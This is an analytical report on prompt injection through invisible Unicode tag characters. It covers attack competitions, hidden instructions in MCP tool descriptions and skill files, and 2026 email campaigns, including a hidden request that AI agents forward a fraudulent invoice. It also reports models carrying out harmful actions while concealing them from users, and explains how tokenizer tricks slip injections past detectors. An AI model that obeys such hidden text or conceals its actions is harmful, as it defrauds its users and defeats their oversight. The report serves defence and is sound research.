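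Several studies build on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their additional filters, so these rates are for the models alone. Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers usually lack.

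In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. This requirement concerned the reply, not whether the injected text was visible. The published success rates therefore understate how often models obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply showed no sign of it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%.

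Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's capability, measured by its score on a hard science test, and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. More capable models tend to be better at decoding hidden text, but these results suggest that this ability can improve without a matching improvement in judging when to ignore the text.

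Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a more recent model, gives results from several tests. Gray Swan ran the first, using 1,804 attacks selected because they had worked on many models. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker was tested on the same scenarios it had trained on. The additional safeguards are probes that look for injected instructions in tool results. The browser test also used a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

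| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without additional safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks | 0.1% | not reported |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% |

Attacks on the same product thus succeed 0.1% or 57% of the time, depending on who attacks it and where. Part of the difference comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity or biology. All the successful attacks by the stronger coding attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. This result may make Fable 5.1 look somewhat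 more resistant than it is, because the classifiers could have diverted the most dangerous requests.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published later the same month, but Anthropic also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's results show a similar gap between kinds of attack. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect ones succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Fable 5.1 also has a successor, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

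None of these figures is specific to text that people cannot see. Anthropic uses an email with hidden text as its example of a prompt injection, but its results don't separate hidden text from visible text. Low overall rates may not hold for invisible characters. In Gray Swan's competition, the judges assessed the model's actions and final reply, but no one checked whether a person would have noticed the injected text. Participants had little reason to make their instructions invisible, especially since the model might not have been able to read them. A real attacker who has to get an email past its recipient has good reason to hide them. Training on attacks in visible words may also protect a model less well against the same words in an unfamiliar encoding.

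## Tool descriptions that a reviewer cannot fully see

Emails and web pages reach an assistant without anyone vouching for them, but the software usually asks a person to approve an outside tool before an agent (an assistant that can take actions) starts using it. This approval is meant to catch malicious tools, but a tool's description may contain text that the person's screen doesn't show.

### How an agent learns what a tool does

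The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents find and use tools that other people provide, such as a database search or a calendar. The agent's software, called the client, connects to a server, the program that offers the tools. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, gives the example of a weather tool named "get_weather", with the description "Get current weather information for a location". The definition also includes an input schema, which sets out the information the tool needs. Here that is a single parameter, "location", described as "City name or zip code".

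The client shows the user part of each tool's definition and asks for approval. It also adds the definitions to the model's context so that the model can decide when to call each tool. The model has little else to go on, so a sentence in a description can influence it much as a developer's instruction would, even if the model never calls the tool.

Embrace The Red's *MCP* describes a server that Rehberger tested in 2025. The server had a tool that printed a message of the day, and the tool's description contained an instruction, written in invisible tag characters, to call a different tool first. The description looked normal in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, but Claude called the other tool first. Claude Desktop asked for permission before each call to an outside tool, which limits the harm, but it did not ask before calls to Anthropic's own tools, such as search. Rehberger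 asked Anthropic to at least make hidden text visible in the interface. When he published, the company had told him only that it could reproduce the behaviour.

### Eight planted instructions

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) compares invisible text with other ways of planting an instruction. Rashidi built a malicious server and a client that exchanged real MCP messages, then tested eight techniques across what Rashidi counts as five parts of the protocol.

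For each technique, the client recorded whether the planted text reached the material an agent would pass to its model, whether it got past a simple filter, whether it was missing from a simulated approval view, and whether the protocol forced a new approval. The filter flagged a text only if it contained both a phrase typical of commands and a term for something sensitive, such as a password.

| Planted instruction | Where it was | Passed the filter | Invisible in the simulated view |
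|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | Description | No | No |
| Command to misuse a different, trusted tool | Description | No | No |
| Command in tag characters | Description | Yes | Yes |
| Request for credentials, worded as help text | Input schema | Yes | No |
| Dangerous setting selected by default | Input schema | Yes | No |
| Name copied from a trusted tool | Tool name | Yes | No |
| False recovery steps | Error message | No | No |
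| Harmless description replaced after approval | Later tool list | No | No |

All eight reached the model's context, and none triggered a new approval. Four passed the filter. The two in the input schema read like configuration rather than commands, the copied name contained no instruction, and the tag characters did not match the letters in the filter's word lists. Of these four, only the tag characters were also invisible in the simulated view.

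Rashidi wrote 25 harmless tool descriptions by hand and ran them through the filter to check that it didn't flag everything. It flagged none. The test is small, and the descriptions weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, a filter that wrongly flags 11% of harmless descriptions would pass all 25 about one time in twenty (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The approval-view results call for more caution because Rashidi simulated the view by removing invisible characters from the delivered text, so the tag characters were bound to disappear. The test involved no human reviewers and did not use a commercial client's approval screen. Rehberger's test in Claude Desktop is better evidence that a real interface fails to show tag characters.

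The simulation also makes the other seven techniques look easier to spot than they are. Error messages, which appear when a tool runs, and replaced descriptions both arrive long after the approval. The study counts them as visible because a person could read them if a client displayed them. In practice, the person who approved the server would have missed three of the eight instructions, rather than the one the study counts as hidden. If the client showed only names and descriptions, that person would also have missed the two in the input schema, for a total of five.

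"None of the eight" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because only one technique changed a definition after approval. It shows that MCP does not require a new approval in that case, though some clients may still ask for one.

Rashidi repeated the tests with three Python libraries for building servers, and all 32 outcomes (eight techniques times four observations) were the same each time. Rashidi takes this as strong evidence that the weakness lies in the protocol. But two of the libraries come from the same official development kit, and the third uses that kit's message formats. The filter and the simulated view also stayed the same, so the outcomes could hardly have differed unless a library altered the text before sending it. Even a library that removed hidden characters would not protect anyone, because the attacker chooses the server's software. Repeating the tests with several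 companies' clients would have been more informative.

The study did not run a language model, so its figures cover only delivery and visibility. Graves found that whether a model obeys what arrives depends partly on the tools it has. The figures also cover only one filter, which Rashidi chose to represent simple keyword checks, so a product with a better filter might catch more.

### An approval view that matches the text

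Rashidi's main proposal is "byte-faithful consent". A client would either show every character the model receives, with a visible placeholder for any that has no picture, or refuse to show the definition until it had dealt with those characters. Displaying the raw bytes would be faithful too, but hardly anyone could read them. In practice, a view for a tool that finds train times might look like this:

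| Contents of the description | Ordinary approval view | Faithful approval view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters only | The sentence | The same sentence |
| The sentence and a Welsh flag | The sentence and a flag | The sentence and a flag, perhaps with a note that the flag is a recognised sequence |
| The sentence and 40 unexpected tag characters | The sentence | The sentence and a marker reading "40 hidden characters", with the decoded text if available |

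A strictly literal view would show a flag emoji built from tag characters as a black flag and six placeholders, which looks like an attack. A client could make an exception for recognised flags and mark every other tag character. It would need similar exceptions for legitimate zero-width characters, or honest developers who write in Persian or Hindi would see warnings throughout their descriptions.

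Rashidi notes that web browsers already draw an empty box when a font lacks a character. But Unicode's guidance exempts tag characters from this, so a client has to override the usual display rules to show them on its approval screen.

Alternatively, a client can delete unexpected invisible characters before displaying the definition or passing it to the model. The two versions then match, and the user has nothing to interpret. But the user never learns that the server tried to hide something, which would be a good reason to reject the server.

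### Definitions that change after approval

An accurate view of a tool's description protects the user only at the moment of approval. In a "rug pull", a server offers a harmless tool, then changes its definition after the user approves it. *ETDI* (2025), an earlier proposal for securing MCP, pointed out that clients often identify an approved tool by its name or version. If those stay the same, the change doesn't prompt these clients to request approval again.

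Rashidi proposes that the client store a hash of the approved definition, a short fingerprint computed from the text. In practice, any change to the text produces a different hash. If the hash of a later definition differs, the client asks the user to approve it again. This also detects changes to invisible characters, because the client computes the hash from code points, not from what appears on screen.

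The hash has to cover the tool's whole definition, including the input schema. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project by jkelly-dev1, a hash of only what the approval dialog showed caught one of eight changes. The new approval screen also has to show any hidden text. Otherwise, a user whose tool has gained a hidden instruction will see old and new descriptions that look identical and will probably assume the warning is a mistake.

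Even a complete hash covers only what the server publishes about a tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes servers that acquire a backdoor while their tools' definitions stay the same, so neither an approval view nor a hash of the definition can detect the backdoor.

The main drawback is extra prompts, and estimates of how often definitions change vary widely. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that Bharti followed 19,099 servers in an MCP registry for 89 days, and only 8.6% ever rewrote their descriptions. The most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes. This suggests that most users would rarely see a new prompt. But Bharti's own paper, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), cautions that the data cover registry descriptions, not the live tools. Registries are a poor place to look for tool changes because, as *Same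 Name, Different Server* (2026) notes, the registry does not keep versions of tool definitions.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changing servers, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions of the servers it examined. At that rate, someone using ten servers with ten tools each would eventually have to reapprove about 33 modified tools, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

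Users who see more prompts also approve more of them out of habit. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Changkun, 2026) treats this as a security weakness in its own right and notes that MCP has no mechanism for matching the level of approval to the risk. A client can make review easier by combining a server's changes into one prompt and highlighting only the words that differ. It could also skip the prompt when a server only removes a tool, but skipping it for small edits would be riskier because one added sentence is enough for an attack.

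### What the protocol and major clients do

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a tool call, and that applications "SHOULD" make clear which tools the model can use. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means a strong recommendation, so MCP requires neither measure. The specification also recommends that tool names contain only unaccented letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, which would exclude invisible characters, but it makes no such recommendation for descriptions.

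When a server notifies clients that its list of tools has changed, the notification prompts them to fetch the new list but not to ask the user about it. A proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a hash of every tool. It was still open on May 1, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from a project that manages MCP servers, and it is not among the changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for the July revision. A published hash would help only if clients compared it with the hash of the definition the user had approved, since a malicious server could change a tool's definition and publish a correct hash of the new one.

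Some clients go further than the protocol. In business and education workspaces, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools that an administrator approved, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. New tools are off by default, and ChatGPT shows changes to existing ones as a comparison of old and new. This amounts to re-approval on change, but it has a different drawback. Administrators get no alert, so a tool may stop working until someone notices. OpenAI does not say whether the comparison reveals invisible characters.

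Public ChatGPT plugins work in a similar way. In jbrodriguez's *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer asks why a small change to one description has not appeared. The reply explains that ChatGPT uses a reviewed snapshot, so the change needs a new review. Microsoft's *securing the model context protocol* (2025) describes a stricter planned rule, under which servers in the Windows registry would not be able to change their tool definitions at runtime.

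Claude Code already dealt with invisible characters in tool definitions, although Rashidi knew of no mainstream client that did. *Prompt Injection Defense*, a chapter of an online book about the program's source code, describes a function that deletes tag characters, zero-width characters and other invisible code points from servers' tool lists. A comment in the code links the function to a report of the same weakness that Rehberger had demonstrated in Claude Desktop.

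Microsoft's VS Code relies more on its users. Its security guide tells them to review MCP servers before trusting them, but doesn't mention hidden characters or renewed approval when a definition changes. Once a user trusts a project, the servers configured in it can start without a separate prompt.

### Skill files

Skills, the instruction files that Rehberger tested in February 2026, have the same gap and often lack even the approval view. A skill is usually a Markdown document (plain text with simple formatting marks) with a short description of when the agent should load it, followed by instructions and sometimes scripts. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can install a skill from a public registry with a single command and no security screening. The agent then loads the file when it seems relevant and treats its contents as authoritative. A developer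 who opens the file first might still miss invisible text.

Claude Code's cleaning function doesn't seem to close this gap. *Prompt Injection Defense* lists four places where the program calls the function, and loading skills isn't one of them. The program also doesn't clean CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, because it treats the file as the user's own words, which is risky when the user has downloaded the project from someone else. Rehberger's February test fits this account, since Claude Code could detect the hidden characters in his skill only if they had reached it.

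Yang and colleagues built a scanner, SkillGate, that checks skills before an agent receives them. It searches each file for 530 suspicious patterns, one of which is a cluster of zero-width characters. If it finds any, it sends the surrounding passages to a language model for a verdict. On a test set of 1,650 files, about 150 of them malicious, it caught 76.9% of the malicious files, missing roughly 35, and wrongly flagged about 17 harmless ones. Two older scanners wrongly flagged 261 and 756. The attackers in the test did not know about SkillGate or adapt to it. Text in invisible characters was one of eight kinds of attack in the set, so the detection rate for hidden text could be well above or below 76.9%.

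## Invisible characters in the email campaigns of 2026

Researchers wrote all the hidden instructions described so far, and Rehberger's scan of public Skills found no sign that criminals had planted any there. But in September and October 2026, two email-filtering companies reported that fraudsters were putting tag characters in their emails. In one campaign the characters broke up suspicious words, and in the other they contained an instruction to an AI agent.

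### A search for injections that found loan offers

Microsoft Defender for Office 365 checks organisations' email for spam, fraud and malicious software. While working on Defender's protection against prompt injection, Microsoft's researchers wrote a signature (a rule that matches a fixed pattern) to find emails containing tag characters. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reports the results.

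Even without the flag emoji, most matches were harmless. Some came from email-security gateways and mailbox providers, and others from security and AI researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. This gave the team a baseline for recognizing a real attack.

The signature matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers looked at a sample and were surprised to find no instructions to AI assistants. The emails offered business loans and lines of credit, and the sender had inserted an invisible tag space (U+E0020) into words such as "funding".

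The recipient sees "funding", but the message contains "fun", the tag space and "ding", so a search for "funding" finds nothing. The extra character can also mislead a machine-learning classifier by changing how the word splits into tokens. The hidden characters carry no message, since they decode only to spaces, so Kochavi and Wolstencroft describe the technique as inserting invisible characters, not as ASCII smuggling in the full sense.

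Prompt injection usually uses tag characters to show a model words that people cannot see, as Goodside did. The loan sender instead used them to stop software from recognising a visible word. The emails contained no hidden instruction for an AI assistant to obey when summarising them.

Spammers have broken up words this way for years. Microsoft (2021) reported several campaigns that put invisible characters inside keywords, and DShield's *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* describes the practice as quite common in the body of phishing emails, especially with soft hyphens. The February 2026 emails were new in their use of the tag block and their scale. Microsoft connects the choice of the tag block to the attention AI security research had brought to it. That is plausible, but the emails don't show where the sender got the idea.

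The campaign also began before it used tag characters and continued after they had largely disappeared from its emails. The security company Fortra had documented it in September 2025, when, according to TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, the sender was using AI-generated emails to target applicants for US Small Business Administration loans.

### What the daily counts measure

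After the jump on February 9, during its most intense phase, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million matching messages each weekday and almost none at weekends. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%. Heavy use of tag characters ended after Friday, May 15, fourteen working weeks after it began, though lighter use continued into June.

TNW points out that Microsoft gives two dates for the peak, February 11 and February 26. The dates are compatible because the earlier one comes from a chart that covers only a week on either side of the start. February 11 was the busiest day of that first week, with just over 2.3 million messages, and the maximum for the whole period was 2.37 million on February 26. The baseline figures do conflict, since the same chart's caption has the baseline in the low thousands while the text gives 21,000 for February 8. With either figure,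 the increase is far too large to be the normal difference between a Sunday and a Monday, and the whole week before it was quiet.

These counts come from telemetry, the data that a product collects automatically while it runs. They are unusually dependable in one respect. A tag character is either in a message or it isn't, so the signature should catch every use of the trick in the text it checks, which no rule can do for an attack that varies its wording. But they cover only email sent to Defender's customers, and they describe only part of what happens between sending a fraudulent email and profiting from it:

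| Stage | What Microsoft published about the loan campaign |
|---|---|
| Attempt: the sender sends a message | Up to 2.37 million a day to Defender's customers, with no total for other email services |
| Detection: a filter flags it | Over 99% flagged by layers that did not depend on the tag characters |
| Delivery: it reaches an inbox | No figure |
| Success: the recipient is deceived | No figure |

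The detection layers included sender and link reputation, brand impersonation checks, and spam classifiers. Defender can also take a picture of a message and read the text from it, which recovers the word as a person sees it. TNW concludes from this evidence that the evasion failed.

That verdict is fair to the campaign's results against Defender, but not quite to the trick itself. Splitting words can't improve the reputation of a sender or a link, so the layers that check reputation would have worked equally well without it. To show whether split words helped emails get past the classifiers that analyze text, Microsoft would have to report how those classifiers performed on their own, ideally compared with their results on the same sender's emails from before February 9. Other companies' filters may also have done worse than Defender.

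Even 1% of the messages on the busiest day would be 23,700 emails. The other layers missed less than 1%, so this is an upper limit on what got past them. The tag-character signature may have stopped many of those emails, so the figure is not an estimate of how many were delivered.

### Why blocking the sender was difficult

On February 9 the emails came from 148 finance-themed domains. The busiest accounted for 30,442 matches, or about 2% of that day's total, so blocking any one domain would have achieved little. The sender built the domain names from a small stock of words such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian", and the 20 busiest domains used only 28 different words between them. A filter can look for that pattern in new domains.

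The sender also distributed the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. Messages from such a service pass many checks that would stop mail from an unknown server, and their links go through the service's own addresses first. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the campaign's volume came from one block of ActiveCampaign's network addresses. Legitimate newsletters come from the same block, so a filter could not simply reject all mail from it.

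ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classifies a message the same way with or without invisible characters, and that it treats heavy use of them as suspicious. If so, the disguise gave the sender no advantage there, but this doesn't explain how the service relayed more than a million of these messages a day. A system that accepts a loan offer in plain text would also accept the disguised version.

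### How a rare character gives its sender away

An invisible character is good evidence of an attack if harmless messages seldom contain it. Zero-width joiners are too common in ordinary text to meet that test, but tag characters are routinely used in email only for flag emoji, which a rule can recognise exactly.

A match is stronger evidence during an attack than at other times. During the campaign, about 96% of the messages that the signature flagged came from its finance-themed domains. Before February 9, most matches were harmless, even after the researchers had excluded flag emoji. A single match is therefore a reason to look more closely, while a sixtyfold increase overnight is hard to explain innocently. For a precise rule, Microsoft recommends combining the tag characters with the finance-themed sender names.

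A spammer who wants to break up a word therefore faces a trade-off. Zero-width spaces and soft hyphens don't attract much attention, but developers have had years to make filters remove them. Tag characters are conspicuous once somebody looks, though a filter may not yet remove them. The sender stopped using tag characters after three months, for unknown reasons. A defender who used only those characters to detect the campaign would then have missed it while it was still running.

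Microsoft advises removing or standardising invisible characters before applying any rule to the text. This would restore the word "funding" in a loan email and delete an instruction written entirely in tag characters.

### Injections aimed at security software

Criminals were already hiding text for AI systems in their emails before October 2026, but mostly to influence the software that decides whether an email is dangerous. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that such attempts made up almost all of the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, had found in real email.

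SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example from September 6, 2025, an email disguised as a Booking.com invoice. It contained a large block of text hidden from the recipient, including an instruction for a language model to classify the message as "benign". The sender hid the text with formatting, not with unusual characters.

Other senders hide text that contains no instructions. IT Brew describes phishing emails padded with unrelated material, such as a love story, in a font too small for people to read. The senders hope that an AI-based filter will give weight to the innocent text and let the email through. A researcher named Wescott counted a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but told the site, "We did not see it work". Sublime Security describes a similar email containing the text of a genuine newsletter. Its software flagged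 the email because of other signs, such as brand impersonation and suspicious links. The company thinks the method could succeed where such signs are weaker.

Whether this padding counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* counts hidden text as an injection only if it contains instructions for an AI system, and says that most of the hidden text security teams find is there to evade scanners. By that definition, the Booking.com email was an injection, but the love story and Microsoft's loan emails were not. The distinction is useful because companies that sell protection against prompt injection have an incentive to count all hidden text as injection.

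Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an AI agent take an action and "indirect" if it tries to change a security system's verdict. Under the more common definition, both are indirect because both arrive inside an email.

### An invoice with a second set of instructions

On October 22, 2026, Sublime saw an invoice fraud campaign that included an instruction for AI agents. The company published a report on October 26, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes its findings in detail.

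The visible part of the email was a familiar fraud. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and presented an invoice for about $88,000 from a North American cybersecurity firm. An invented chain of earlier replies made the purchase look genuine, and the email claimed that a 10% discount was about to expire. The recipients were typically financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts.

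Fraudsters were using nearly the same story on a large scale without any injection. In early September, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments to pay almost $50,000. These emails too included an invented thread and a fake invoice, supposedly from the software company ServiceNow.

The October emails added a hidden request that an AI agent forward the message and its attached invoice to an address at the recipient's company. The address looked like one the accounts department might use. The request involved no password, payment or outside recipient, so an agent that already sorts invoices might have treated it as routine. An invoice forwarded from the controller's account would also look more trustworthy to the accounts staff than one from a stranger. Some companies automatically process whatever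 arrives at such an address.

The sender hid the request by writing it in tag characters and formatting it as tiny white text. Either method would have concealed it from most readers. The tag characters also hid the wording from filters that search for ordinary letters, and the formatting made any boxes a mail program drew in place of the characters hard to see. But both methods are suspicious in themselves, and Sublime's software used them as evidence, along with the first-time sender, the request for money and the false thread.

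Reading the text from a picture of the message is one way to catch the split words in the loan emails, but it would not have revealed this request, because the picture would show only the invoice fraud. A filter would have to examine the underlying text, or detect that it contained more than the picture.

### No agent is known to have obeyed

Trent reports no case in which an agent forwarded one of these emails, either at a targeted company or in Sublime's own tests. Sublime gave the message to several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text. Some included it in their summaries, which means they had decoded it. Others recognised it as an injection and recommended reporting the email.

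Neither omitting the request from a summary nor repeating it shows that a model resisted it. A model that omitted the request may never have read it, and a summary is weak evidence of what a model would do with permission to forward mail. A more informative test would give each model a mailbox and a forwarding tool, then check whether it forwarded the email.

The fraud could have failed even if the agent obeyed. The sender had apparently researched the target companies to construct the address, but if no such mailbox existed, the forwarded email would not have been delivered. If it was delivered, a person or program in the accounts department still had to approve the payment.

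Trent expects the technique to spread because criminals copy methods that prove effective. There is no evidence yet that this one is effective, but it may spread anyway because senders have little to lose by trying it. The visible fraud still works on people even if no agent reads the hidden text, and the only drawback for the sender is a greater risk of detection. The technique's appearance in a real campaign therefore shows little more than that a criminal thought it worth trying.

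### Barracuda's findings, and what vendors can see

Two weeks before Sublime saw the invoice emails, another email security company, Barracuda, reported a campaign that targeted both people and their AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email that resembled internal correspondence from a public-sector organisation and carried a password-protected attachment, which many filters cannot open. A hidden instruction could make the recipient's assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. The aim was to use the assistant to persuade its user, much as FireTail's false calendar entries did with Gemini.

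Barracuda lists four common ways of hiding such instructions. Two of them, zero-width characters and Base64, concern the encoding of text. Base64 rewrites data as a string of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so a person can see the text but not read it. The other two, HTML comments and invisible formatting, leave the words in plain letters. Mascellino does not link any of the four to the email that Barracuda analysed, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its findings are better evidence that criminals are writing instructions for AI assistants than that they are using unusual encodings to hide them.

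The dates of these reports are also weak evidence of when the attacks began. Sublime announced its protection against email prompt injection on October 21, the day before it saw the invoice campaign. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company that starts looking for a particular attack will often find some that it would previously have classified as ordinary fraud. Microsoft's evidence is clearer because its signature was running before February 9 and recorded the change.

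In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection, hidden or not. The true number could be higher, because a company that filters email sees the message arrive but may not see what an agent does with it. If an agent had forwarded the false invoice, the evidence would have been a routine-looking internal email from a financial controller to the accounts department.

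## Detectors that split text differently from the model they protect

Many detectors are themselves language models, usually small ones. A typical detector is a classifier with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) that outputs only a label such as "benign" or "malicious". It has its own tokenizer, which may split a message differently from the tokenizer of the large model it protects.

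Suppose a classifier's training data often contained the word "invoice" as a single token. If someone mistypes it as "invioce", the classifier receives several fragments that rarely appeared together in that data. Another tokenizer might keep more of the word intact. The large model the classifier protects may also recognise the word from the fragments, because it was trained on far more text, including many misspellings.

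Large models handle fragmented text well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary questions split in ways their tokenizers would never produce. Across 20 benchmarks, the models kept between 73% and 93% of their normal performance with random splits, and between 62% and 91% when every character was its own token. The model with the best normal scores kept the most. Tolerance also varies by language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

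Zheng and colleagues traced this ability to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, models seemed to treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes and imitated them, producing nonsense. Afterwards, they answered fluently. The researchers chose the tokens directly, whereas the sender of an email can only change the text, which the model's tokenizer then splits in its usual way. But altered words also tend to split into unfamiliar fragments, so the results help explain why a model can read what a classifier misses.

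### What two evasion studies counted

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of character changes varied widely across six detectors. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that resistance to one kind of alteration varied with the type of tokenizer, with Unigram the most resistant and WordPiece the least.

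Schulz and colleagues tested nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks and three tokenizers, on 1,000 samples each:

| Task | Tokenizer | Samples caught before alteration | Share of those missed after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% |
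| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% |
| Toxic language | BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% |
| Toxic language | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% |
| Toxic language | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% |

The paper reports an average of 55.62% for WordPiece, but most of that comes from the spam and toxicity classifiers. The injection detector lost only 11.90%.

The Unigram injection detector lost nothing, but it had little to lose. Of the 1,000 injection samples, it caught 356 with or without the alteration. The WordPiece detector fell from 588 to about 518, and the BPE detector from 622 to about 609. Anyone who chose the Unigram detector for its resistance would therefore have let through more of these samples than with either of the others, even under attack. (The samples came from an online game about tricking a chatbot, and some may not have been clear attacks, which would lower all three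 detection rates.)

The tokenizers also belonged to different model families, so the table alone can't show that the tokenizer made the difference. Hackett and colleagues' results suggest that a Unigram tokenizer offers no general protection. Three of their six detectors use DeBERTa, a family that Schulz and colleagues recommend for its Unigram tokenizer. One of these caught 99.85% of the unaltered injections but missed about 70% after character changes. Schulz and colleagues also cite an earlier attack aimed at Unigram tokenizers, though it often produced text that the large model could not fully interpret.

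Hackett and colleagues tested five detectors on altered prompt injections and found average miss rates from 20% to 88%. These rates count every altered sample that a detector labeled benign, including those it would have missed unaltered. One detector missed an average of 77% of altered samples, but it had also missed about 62% of the unaltered ones.

### A missed detection is not an obeyed instruction

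Neither study measured how often a model obeyed the altered text. Schulz and colleagues gave two examples to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. One asked it to state the prompt above in French, and the other asked it to reveal a password. In both the original and altered versions, the model translated the words "the prompt above" rather than the prompt itself, and refused to reveal a password. It evidently understood the altered text, but the attacks failed in both versions.

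Hackett and colleagues placed their detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, but they counted an attempt as successful if the detector missed it, regardless of how the model responded. They say they checked whether the altered prompts still worked, but that this needs more rigorous measurement. Some alterations probably weakened the attack. In one published example, a request for "sensitive" information about a patient became a request for "specific" information, so the detector's "benign" verdict was closer to correct than it would have been for the original prompt.

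The risk to a user depends on how often the detector misses an altered injection and how often the model obeys one that gets through. If the detector misses 12% and the model obeys 1% of those, about one attempt in 800 succeeds. If the model obeyed half of them, the same detector would be nearly useless against someone who can send many emails.

### Changing the split before classification

Replacing a detector's tokenizer normally means retraining the detector, so Schulz and colleagues proposed adding a Unigram tokenizer that splits the text first. If a fragment is in the detector's vocabulary, the detector receives its identifier from that vocabulary. Otherwise, the detector's own tokenizer breaks the fragment into smaller pieces.

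With this layer, the share of caught injections that the alteration could hide fell from 11.90% to 0.17% for the WordPiece detector and from 2.09% to zero for the BPE detector. The average for all six BPE and WordPiece classifiers fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. This is better evidence that tokenization matters than the comparison between families, because each classifier stayed the same and only the split changed. But the split is only part of the problem. Even with the layer, the WordPiece toxicity classifier lost 22.93% of its detections, and the BPE spam classifier's losses fell only from 4.28% to 4.08%.

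The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the layer. This is a serious gap because the classifier was trained on text split one way and now receives text split another way, so it could make new mistakes on harmless messages or unaltered attacks. A developer would have to test the layer on both before using it.

### Counting characters per token

Unusual splits can be evidence of disguise. A BPE tokenizer keeps only common strings whole, so disguised text tends to produce more and shorter tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes dividing a text's character count by its token count and flagging the text if the result is too low.

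Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns it into 128 tokens, or 4.79 characters per token. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet keeps the length the same but raises the number of tokens to 294, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter passes the original and flags the ciphered version.

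The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts, encoded each in five ways and tested four tokenizers. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%. They apparently chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

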